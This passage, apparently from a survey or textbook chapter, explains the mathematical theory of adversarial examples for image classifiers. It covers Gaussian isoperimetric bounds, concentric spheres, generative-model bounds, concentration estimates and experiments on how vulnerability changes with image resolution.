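The proof derives the bound from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The slope of Φ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, so the map shrinks the distance between any two points to at most about 0.4 times its original value. Let B be the set of Gaussian vectors that Φ maps into A, so B has probability V. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding B by a distance t raises its probability to at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(V) + t)$. With $t = \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon$,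 Φ maps every point of the expanded set to within ε of A, which gives the inequality for the cube.

If A fills half of the cube, $\Phi^{-1}(V)$ is zero, and a standard estimate of the Gaussian tail shows that the uncovered volume is at most

$$\frac{\exp(-\pi \epsilon^2)}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

At ε = 1 this is 0.7%. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, although the cube's diagonal grows like $\sqrt{n}$. A step of length 1 is a root-mean-square change of 0.036 per pixel for an MNIST digit and 0.0026 per value for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Wide random networks of fixed depth have the same scaling, but here it comes from the shape of the cube rather than the weights. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared error γ by setting $\epsilon^2 = n\gamma$. The exponential becomes $\exp(-\pi n \gamma)$, so for a fixed γ the uncovered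 volume shrinks exponentially with n.

The theorem as printed has $\exp(-2\pi\epsilon^2)$ instead of $\exp(-\pi\epsilon^2)$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this in a footnote, and their exponent follows from the proof. At ε = 1 the printed formula would allow only 0.03% of the cube to remain uncovered, and at larger distances it is false. For example, if a cut perpendicular to a long diagonal divides a cube of very high dimension in half, the volume at a distance of more than 2 from one half is about twice what the printed formula allows.

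The bound is much weaker for realistic l-infinity limits. The same formula applies, but these limits are far below 1. At 4/255, the limit used for the ImageNet classifiers mentioned earlier, up to 97% of a region that fills half of the cube could be safe. Shafahi and colleagues argue that this weakness is inherent, and the cut along one axis shows why. An attacker has to change one coordinate by the full distance to the cut, and changing the others doesn't help.

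Counting changed pixels gives a more useful result. For points spread uniformly over the cube, at least a fraction $1 - 2\exp(-k^2/n)$ either already have another label or can get one by changing at most k coordinates. To reach 95%, k must be about 54 for an MNIST digit (7% of its pixels) and about 745 for the colour photograph (0.5% of its values). Each changed coordinate can move anywhere within its range, so the changes may be easy to see.

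### The size of the source region

The bound for half the cube applies to every smaller region too, but it then wastes information. If a region fills a fraction f of the cube, its complement has volume 1 − f, and the full inequality limits the safe volume to

$$1 - \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-f) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right).$$

Dividing by f gives the largest share of the region itself that can be safe. The last column of the table gives a distance that is enough to move at least half of the points in the region, measured by volume, to another label.

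| Region's share of the cube | Safe at ε = 0.4, at most | Safe at ε = 1, at most | Distance that is enough for half the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32% | 1.2% | 0.27 |
| 1/10 | 11% | 0.08% | 0.14 |
| 1/100 | 4.4% | 0.007% | 0.10 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.1% | 0.001% | 0.08 |

So small source regions are easier to leave, but the distance falls slowly as the region shrinks. Making a region 500 times smaller reduces the distance in the last column by a factor of only about 3.4. A classifier with a thousand labels must have at least one region that fills no more than a thousandth of the cube, and at least 98% of that region's volume lies within 0.4 of a point with another label.

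These percentages are shares of volume, so they apply to a point drawn uniformly from the region. For an image classifier, such a point would almost always look like static. Applying the theorem to photographs requires an assumption about where in the cube the photographs are.

### The density of a class

Shafahi and colleagues describe the images of a class c by a probability density on the cube, and call its highest value $U_c$. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1 everywhere, so $U_c$ is 1, the lowest possible value. A class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube has a $U_c$ of 10. An image of the class falls in any given set with a probability of at most $U_c$ times the set's volume, and applying this to the set of safe points gives the theorem. If the region labelled c fills at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

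$$1 - U_c \, \frac{\exp(-\pi\epsilon^2)}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

a random image of class c is either misclassified already or has another label within distance ε. At most one label can fill more than half of the cube, so the theorem covers every class except possibly one.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption about density, because in high dimensions even a widely spread class can have an enormous $U_c$. Suppose a class of 28 by 28 images is uniform over a box that covers 90% of each pixel's range. The box's volume is $0.9^{784}$, or about $10^{-36}$, so $U_c$ is about $10^{36}$. The bound is then below zero, and so guarantees nothing, for every ε up to about 5.0. It rises to 99% at about 5.2. For comparison, an MNIST digit has a length of about 9 as a vector.

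Higher resolution does not make the bound more useful if the volume of a class shrinks like $e^{-an}$. In that case $U_c$ is at least $e^{an}$, and the bound gives no information until the MSE reaches about $a/\pi$, which does not depend on n. For the box that covers 90% of each pixel's range, this threshold is a root-mean-square change of 0.18 per pixel at any resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make the same objection in terms of localisation, the property that nearly all images of a class lie in a set of exponentially small volume. Whether photographs have this property is an empirical question.

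A class may still be vulnerable when the bound is empty. If the region labelled c were only the box, the small-region effect would make nearly all of its images vulnerable. The class can be robust only if the classifier surrounds the box with a wide buffer also labelled c. The theorem cannot rule out such a buffer when the class is tiny compared with half of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee that needs no limit on the density. If the images of a class occupy a volume of at least $\frac{1}{2}\exp(-\pi\epsilon^2)$ and the region with their label fills less than half of the cube, then at least one of those images is within ε of a point with another label. At ε = 10 the required volume is only about $10^{-137}$, but for a photograph with 150,528 values, a box of that volume with equal sides still covers 99.8% of each value's range.

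Real images may even lie on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, in which case their volume is zero and $U_c$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little uniform noise to each pixel, which gives the class some volume, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes $U_c$ finite but not necessarily small. In the extreme case of a class with a single image, noise of up to 0.1 in either direction gives a density of $5^{784}$ for images of MNIST's size, which is far too high for the theorem to give a useful bound.

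A thought experiment with enlarged MNIST digits shows how concentration can cancel the effect of dimension. Each pixel of an image becomes a block of b by b identical pixels. Shafahi and colleagues proved that if no classifier of the original digits can avoid adversarial examples at distance ε for a given share of images, then no classifier of the enlarged digits can avoid them at distance bε for the same share, and vice versa. For one direction, they build a small-image classifier by enlarging each small image and giving it to a large-image classifier. Copying the pixels of a perturbation in this way increases its length from ε to bε. For the other direction, they build a large-image classifier by averaging each block and giving the resulting small image to a small-image classifier.

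A perturbation of size bε on the enlarged digit has the same MSE as one of size ε on the original, so the best achievable robustness per pixel does not depend on resolution here. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grew when they enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way. That growth must therefore come from the networks and their training.

The classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube, so that the labelled regions no longer have to fill it. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, but that failure would be different and perhaps less dangerous.

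### Concentric spheres

The theorem on the cube counts every change of label, including correct ones. If two classes fill adjacent halves of the cube, even a perfect classifier has most of its inputs near the boundary, and an input that crosses it belongs to the other class. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a case in which an attack cannot change the true class. The data lie on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. An attack has to stay on the starting sphere, so any change from the correct label is an error.

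They assume that the points are uniform on each sphere and that the classifier gets some share μ of the inner sphere wrong. For a given μ, the set of errors that stays farthest from the other points on average is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions even a small cap has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the sphere is. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

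$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate to about two in a million.

In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but their attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With an error rate of one in ten million, the maximum average distance would be about 0.23, so the network was somewhat more fragile than its error rate required. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, with one to eight hidden layers. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum.

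On this dataset, then, a network has adversarial examples if and only if it makes any errors. One of the three designs can avoid errors entirely. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it makes no errors if all 500 coefficients of the ellipsoid lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range. After training on one million, most were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was far too low to detect by sampling. The network adds up 500 terms, so the errors in the coefficients average out for a typical point, but an attacker can search for a point where they do not.

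*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a quite different kind of robust classifier. Its method connects any two points closer than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the inner points are all connected to one another and the outer ones are isolated. A small perturbation does not change this pattern. A nearest-neighbour classifier would fail, because points on the outer sphere are generally closer to points on the inner sphere (about 1.64) than to one another.

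The bound is strong because the sphere is perfectly symmetric, and image data lack that symmetry. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used one of these directions to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

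### Smooth generative models

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images are generated. They assume that a smooth function g, the generator, turns a vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers into an image. In the simplest case, smooth means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

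The proof has the same form as the one for the cube. Each label corresponds to a set of vectors z, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that most of these vectors are close to the set's boundary, and smoothness carries the short distance over to the images. If no label applies to more than half of the generated images, at least a fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \; \exp\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

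of them have another generated image with a different label within distance η. At η = 2L this is 83%.

The size of a class here is its probability under the data, not its share of the volume, so it doesn't matter if the images occupy a vanishingly small part of the cube. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With a suitable scaling, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so a perturbation of 2L is small relative to the image only if L is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. With d = 100 and L = 1, the perturbation is about a fifth of the image's length, which is perceptible.

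Images in smaller classes are again easier to push into another class. With K equally common classes and a perturbation of length L, up to 32% of images may be safe if K is 2, but only 11% if K is 10 and 2% if K is 1,000. These figures nearly match those for the cube at ε = 0.4, because $\sqrt{2\pi} \times 0.4$ is very close to 1.

The bound is exact if the generator stretches all distances by the factor L and two classes meet at a flat boundary in the space of z. Complicated boundaries put more points close to the other class. If the two classes alternate in a 100-dimensional chessboard pattern of cubes with sides of length 1, at least 99% of points are within 0.05 of the other class, compared with only 4% for a single flat boundary through the centre.

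These distances are between generated images, but an attacker can also use images the generator could not produce. Fawzi and colleagues show that if the defender replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifies that instead, this attacker still needs a perturbation at least half as large as one restricted to generated images would need against the original classifier. They also prove that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a small perturbation that changes the label that both classifiers assign, which may help explain why attacks on one network often work on another.

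To compare the theory with trained networks, they fitted generators with d = 100 to CIFAR-10 and to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives the perturbation that is enough to change the predicted class for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the typical image length.

| | Limit for any classifier | Trained networks, generated images only | Trained networks, any perturbation |
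|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, three ordinary networks | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 | 0.004–0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, two ordinary networks | 0.10 | 0.005–0.006 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained network | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were more than 400 times as fragile as the theory requires, and adversarial training closed only part of the gap. Some of the gap comes from loose estimates of the generator's smoothness. When Fawzi and colleagues measured distances in the space of z instead, where smoothness plays no role, the limit was 0.016 for both datasets and the networks reached 0.0025 to 0.0066. Even so, this kind of geometry seems to account for only a small part of ordinary networks' fragility.

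The theorem applies to any classifier, including human vision, so Fawzi and colleagues also use it to reason about natural images. If people need large perturbations before they see a different object, then no smooth generator with a very large d can describe those images.

### What the proofs leave to the attacker

All three results show that a nearby point with another label exists, but not how to find it. As with the linear classifier, a step in a random direction may have to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the best one. Shafahi and colleagues accept that flat or obscure classification functions could make adversarial examples too hard to compute, even where they must exist. This difficulty gives ordinary networks little protection, since gradient attacks already succeed against them at distances far below the theoretical limits.

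The proofs also treat everything outside the source region as a single target. An attacker who wants one particular label may have to reach a region that fills only a tiny part of the cube and can be farther away.

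## Testing the geometric bound on real images

The bound on the cube holds for any classifier, but it guarantees adversarial examples only if the images of a class are spread over a large part of the cube. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers have had to estimate its spread from samples.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that the data must be localised if a robust classifier exists. A class is localised with exponent a if all but a small share δ of its images lie in a set of volume at most $C e^{-an}$, where n is the number of coordinates and C is a constant.

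Pal and colleagues call this property concentration. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues renamed it because "concentration of measure" already means almost the opposite. That term refers to the fact that, in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set of reasonable size.

The theorem assumes that the data lie inside a ball of radius 1 and not too close to its edge. If a classifier misclassifies at most a fraction δ of the images, even when an attacker may move each one by ε, then at least one class is localised with exponent ε. If there are K equally common classes, every class is localised with exponent ε, but the fraction of images outside the small set can then be as large as Kδ.

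For the proof, let A be the region with a certain label and S the set of its safe points, which have no other label within ε. A ball of radius ε around any point of S lies entirely in A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a minimum for the volume of all these balls together, and it implies

$$\mathrm{vol}(S)^{1/n} + \epsilon \, \mathrm{vol}(B)^{1/n} \le \mathrm{vol}(A)^{1/n},$$

where B is the unit ball. Since A is part of B, the volume of S is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ times that of A, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon n}$ times. With 784 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the safe points make up at most about $10^{-36}$ of the region, and a robust classifier needs nearly all images of the class to be among them.

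The bound of Shafahi and colleagues implies a similar condition for the cube. A class whose region fills at most half of the cube can be robust up to an MSE of γ only if its exponent is at least about πγ.

Localisation is not sufficient for robustness, because two classes could share the same small set, and then no classifier could tell them apart even without an attack. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore requires separation. Each class needs a set that contains all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share η of the class's images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set, with separate handling for points where these expanded sets overlap. The classifier's error under attack is at most δ + η. The condition sets no explicit limit on volume, but if two sets are far apart in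 a high-dimensional cube, at least one of them must be small.

They illustrate this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 of a pole, with distances from the pole distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The first class's density has no upper limit near the pole, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes perfectly. An attack of length 0.01 succeeds on the tenth of the first class closest to the cut. In high dimensions it almost never succeeds on the second class, because nearly all of that class is close to the equator. If the classes are equally common, the error under attack is about 5%, however large n is.

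The sufficient condition shows only that a robust classifier exists, and gives no general way to find it.

### Estimating the volume of an image class

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised, using three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes of 300.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs in 30 classes of 500, taken from Food-101.
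- ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images from ten image generators, and the task is to say which generator made an image.

They shrank the original images to several sizes to vary the number of coordinates without changing the subjects of the pictures. Earlier studies had mostly compared different datasets or enlarged small images artificially.

To estimate a class's volume, they drew a box around all its images. The sides of the box followed the class's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The volume is the product of the sides, and the exponent is

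$$a = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{vol}(\text{box})}{n}.$$

The table shows the average exponent over the classes of each dataset, and the exponent of a box around images from all classes together.

| Images | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
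| Food-30, all classes | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

An exponent of 0.80 corresponds to a box with sides 45% as long as a pixel's range, and an exponent of 2.91 to one with sides of about 5%. The volume would shrink exponentially as n grows even if the exponent were fixed, but here it shrinks faster because the exponent also rises.

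With these exponents, the geometric bound is informative only for very large perturbations. For a class with exponent a, it guarantees nothing until the MSE reaches about a/π. For a = 0.80 this threshold is about 0.25, which is enough to erase the picture. Replacing a whole image with uniform mid-grey changes no value by more than 0.5, so the MSE is at most 0.25. For a = 2.91 the threshold is 0.93, close to the MSE of 1 between an entirely black image and an entirely white one. The attacks on the trained networks mostly needed an MSE of 0.0001 or less. At 0.0001, for 32-pixel images with an exponent of 0.80, the bound's minimum for the share of vulnerable images is a negative number with more than a thousand digits.

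The exponents may be inaccurate. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than coordinates, and a 96-pixel image has 27,648 coordinates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore produced at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. For VegSeed, this meant about 100 altered copies of each of 300 photographs. These copies probably vary much less in many directions than new photographs would, which makes the box too thin. The researchers describe the copies as a numerical device and do not claim that they represent the true distribution.

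The box is too small when there are barely more images than coordinates, even if the images are independent. For 30,000 independent samples from a Gaussian distribution, random-matrix theory implies that the exponent is too high by about 0.39 at 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32, so some of the rise with resolution is probably an artefact. However, the box has corners that contain no images. Nearly all of a Gaussian cloud lies in a set much smaller than the box around 30,000 of its points, which makes the exponent too low by roughly 0.7. These errors partly cancel, but it is hard to say which is larger for real images.

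The conclusion about the bound doesn't depend on getting this right. For the bound to be useful at an MSE of 0.0001, the exponent would have to be below about 0.0003, which means a class would have to fill a box covering 99.97% of every pixel's range. The lowest average in the table is more than 2,500 times that limit.

At 96 pixels, the box around all of ResynthDB has an exponent of 2.46, compared with 2.70 for an average class. The classes therefore share most of their localisation, presumably because neighbouring pixels in any natural-looking picture are similar. This localisation shows that pictures occupy a tiny part of the cube, but a robust classifier also needs the classes to be far apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check this separation for real images, so they turned to attacks on trained networks.

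### Attacks at four resolutions

For the attacks, the researchers used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side. They trained four kinds of network: the convolutional networks MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model whose weights they left unchanged. Each kind came in four versions. One had no defence, one compressed its input as a JPEG, one removed noise from its input, and one had adversarial training. Across the four resolutions and three datasets, this makes 192 networks.

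They attacked each network with PGD in small steps, with practically no limit on the perturbation's length, and stopped as soon as the label became wrong. For each network, they report the MSE that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table gives this MSE and the corresponding Euclidean length for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution.

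| | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
| VegSeed, MSE in millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed, Euclidean length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, MSE in millionths | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30, Euclidean length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, MSE in millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
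| ResynthDB, Euclidean length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

From 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. It fell for every combination of network and defence on Food-30 (by factors of 5 to 28) and ResynthDB (by factors of 6 to about 340), not only for the most robust networks.

The 15-fold fall on VegSeed is less reliable than it looks, because the most robust network was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels but a ResNet-50 at the other sizes. The figure for the adversarially trained EfficientNet fell from 667 millionths at 64 pixels to 68 at 128, a tenfold drop in one step. The attack may have worked badly on the smaller network. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 alone, the fall from 64 to 400 pixels was about 5.6-fold, almost the same as on Food-30.

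Adversarial training produced the most robust network in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels. On Food-30, it affected robustness more than resolution did. At 400 pixels, it raised the MSE needed to fool a ResNet-50 from 1.7 to 57 millionths, a factor of 33. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 400 pixels still took a larger MSE than fooling an undefended one at 64 pixels.

A larger input layer can't be the whole cause of the trend. The CLIP networks resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so they always have the same number of inputs. Yet the MSE for the undefended CLIP network still fell by factors of 6.5 on Food-30, 10 on VegSeed and 26 on ResynthDB. Finer detail in the images, or the attacker's ability to alter that detail, must be part of the cause. The networks also tended to be more accurate on clean images at higher resolution, which suggests that they had learned to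 use some of the extra detail.

### Whether high resolution makes attacks easier

Measured by Euclidean length, the Food-30 results show the opposite trend. The distance to the boundary rises from about 2.0 to 5.2, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation for the 400-pixel image. The distance also rises for undefended networks on this dataset, from 0.41 to 0.91 for ResNet-50.

Both descriptions are correct. Between these resolutions, the diagonal of the cube grows by a factor of 6.25, while the distance grows only by a factor of about 2.7, so the boundary gets closer relative to the size of the space or the length of a typical image. The root-mean-square change per value falls from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels of an 8-bit image. MSE is probably the more sensible measure of how strongly the picture has to change. But the boundaries do not move towards the images in the ordinary sense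 of distance.

Going from 64 to 400 pixels reduces the MSE about 5.6-fold in the most robust Food-30 networks, roughly halfway on a logarithmic scale between two simple cases. In a wide random network of fixed depth, the Euclidean distance stays the same as n grows, so the MSE should fall 39-fold. If the extra pixels only repeated the information in the old ones and the network made the best use of them, the MSE would not fall at all.

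On ResynthDB, some networks did worse than the random case predicts. The Euclidean distance fell from about 0.29 to 0.16 for the undefended ResNet-50, and from 0.94 to 0.32 for the adversarially trained MobileNet. Attacks on these networks got easier by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when classification relies on weak cues. This seems plausible here, since traces of a particular generator may consist of fine patterns that shrinking an image would remove. If so, the drop would reflect the task as much as the dimension.

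### Digits with duplicated pixels

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits, which adds pixels but no information. By their theorem, doubling the side of the image doubles the best achievable Euclidean distance to an adversarial example, so the mean squared error stays the same. After ordinary training, networks for larger digits were far more vulnerable than those for the originals. After adversarial training, the curve of successful attacks against Euclidean perturbation size was twice as wide for 56-pixel digits as for 28-pixel digits, and twice as wide again for 112-pixel digits, as the theorem predicts. The extra vulnerability therefore came from ordinary training, which did not use the redundancy in the larger images.

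Shafahi and colleagues also compared two image datasets of almost equal dimension. MNIST digits at 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are less alike, so the classes are more spread out and have a lower maximum density.

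This reading is reasonable, but the experiment can't separate the effect of spread from that of other differences. The photographs' classes may also lie closer together or require subtler cues to distinguish. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle what happens with natural images, whose extra pixels do carry new information.

### Measuring concentration directly

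Another approach measures the size of a set by its probability under the data instead of its volume. The concentration function h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have if the set itself has probability at least α. The data are concentrated if h(α, ε) is close to 1 even when ε is small. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves that, for such data, any classifier with a constant error rate is vulnerable to small perturbations. The images a classifier gets wrong form a set whose probability is its ordinary error rate. If that rate is α, the error rate under attack is at least h(α, ε), provided that small perturbations don't change an image's true class.

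If h is close to 1 for photographs, no imperfect classifier can be robust. Computing h exactly would require knowing the distribution and checking every possible set. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) therefore searched among simple shapes, because a flexible shape can overfit. For example, tiny balls around 5% of the training images contain 5% of the training set and expand very little, but they contain almost no new images.

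For l-infinity perturbations, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, covered each cluster with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then used test images to measure the size of the region and of its expansion. They proved that with more boxes and enough images, the value given by the best region of this kind would approach the true h, but their search may not find that region.

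Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used an even simpler shape, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so the size of the expansion is easy to compute. Half-spaces are also optimal for some Gaussian distributions, so they could check their method against a known answer. For independent Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, with α = 0.5 and ε = 1, the smallest possible expansion covers 84.13% of the distribution, and their search found one covering 84.18%. The method of Mahloujifar and colleagues found no set whose expansion covered less than 100%.

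The table compares the two estimates with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. For each estimate, the error rates are the shares of test images that fall in the region found and in that region's expansion.

| Data and l-infinity limit | Method | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 1.25% | 1.75% |
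| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The trained CIFAR-10 network also made more errors without an attack, so the rows aren't quite comparable. When Mahloujifar and colleagues required an error region about as large as the network's, their region grew from 14.22% to 29.21%, still far below the network's 52.96%. The network dates from 2017, and later networks are more robust, so the gap is smaller today.

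In 2019, the MNIST network seemed close to the limit, with an error of 10.70% under attack compared with 8.28% for boxes that had a similar error rate without an attack. The half-space result shows that the gap looked small mostly because the search was weak. Shafahi and colleagues had also suspected that their adversarially trained MNIST networks were near a fundamental limit. But for Euclidean perturbations of 1.5, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that grew only from 1.08% to 2.12%, while the best trained network they compared it with had an error of 20% under attack. At least for these datasets, concentration seems to explain very little of the vulnerability.

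The expansion can be so small because the pixels of real images rise and fall together, so the images vary far more along some directions than a small perturbation can change them. As a simplified example, suppose the error region is the darkest 5% of images and average brightness follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.12. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031, can shift the average brightness by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the region grows from 5% to about 8%. If all 3,072 values were independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.0045. The same attack could then shift the average by about seven standard deviations and move practically every image into the error region.

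Apart from sampling error, both search methods can only overestimate h, because a set they missed might expand even less. So the minimum error under attack that concentration guarantees is at most about 6.3% for CIFAR-10 at these settings. This doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier with error that low, because Prescott and colleagues construct the classifier in the argument, which is correct everywhere outside the half-space, from the true labels, and a learning algorithm doesn't have those. A trained network's errors may also be scattered in many small pockets close to most images, and would then expand much faster than a half-space of the same probability.

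## How much of the input space each class occupies

The geometric bound depends on the fraction of the cube's volume that each label covers. Test images provide almost no information about this fraction. The obvious way to measure it is to give the classifier images with uniformly random pixel values and count how often it assigns each label. For very wide untrained networks, the fractions can be calculated from theory without sampling.

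### Untrained networks that favour one label

A random network with two labels assigns each label to half of the inputs on average over draws of the weights, because nothing distinguishes the labels. But a single network can give nearly all inputs the same label. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) shows that the architecture alone can cause this imbalance.

Francazi and colleagues fix a random network's weights and study how its outputs vary over the inputs, whereas most theory of random networks fixes an input and averages over the weights. Suppose the network has one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, and the inputs are Gaussian noise with mean zero. The output for label c is $\sum_i w_{ci} h_i(x)$, where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit i. Every hidden unit has the same average output $\bar h$ over the inputs, which is positive because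 a ReLU's output is never negative. The average output for label c is then $\bar h \sum_i w_{ci}$.

The weights have random signs, but they don't cancel completely. With N units and weights of variance $\sigma^2/N$, the sum of the weights has a typical size of σ for any N. Each label therefore has a random advantage or handicap that is the same for every input, and widening the network does not remove it.

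How much this matters depends on how strongly the outputs vary from input to input. Francazi and colleagues divide the variance of the average output over draws of the weights by the variance of the output over inputs. With one hidden layer, this ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{\bar h^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

which is $1/(\pi - 1)$, or about 0.47, for ReLU units. Their formulas imply that one label's share of the inputs is $\Phi(\sqrt{\gamma}\, Z)$, where Φ is the function from the geometric bound and Z is a standard Gaussian number drawn once per network. If γ is 0, both labels get half of the inputs. If γ is 1, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and above 1 very uneven splits are the most likely. At 0.47, the more common label gets at least 68% of the inputs in half of all draws and at least 90% in 6% of draws.

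The bias disappears on centred inputs if the activation function is odd, like tanh, or if the designer subtracts the average output from each ReLU. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group of units, strengthens the bias because that value has a higher average and varies less relative to it. With groups of four ReLU units, γ is about 2.4, and the more common label typically gets 85% of the inputs. Adding more ReLU layers also strengthens the bias.

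Inputs that are not centred at zero can cause the bias even in a linear network. If the average input value is K standard deviations from zero, γ is $K^2$. Uniformly random pixel values between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so γ is 3. Geometrically, the boundary of a linear classifier without a constant term passes through the corner of the cube where every pixel is black, so it usually divides the cube unequally.

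For deeper ReLU networks, γ also follows from Bartlett and colleagues' formula for how each layer reduces the angle between two inputs. If c is the cosine of the angle between two typical inputs after the last hidden layer, γ is c/(1 − c). Two centred Gaussian inputs start out perpendicular, while two uniformly random images in the cube start out about 41 degrees apart. The table shows the resulting values of γ and, in brackets, the median share of the more common label.

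| Random network | Centred Gaussian inputs | Uniform inputs from the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 (50%) | 3 (88%) |
| 1 hidden ReLU layer | 0.47 (68%) | 3.7 (90%) |
| 3 hidden ReLU layers | 1.5 (80%) | 5.3 (94%) |
| 10 hidden ReLU layers | 6.8 (96%) | 12.4 (99%) |

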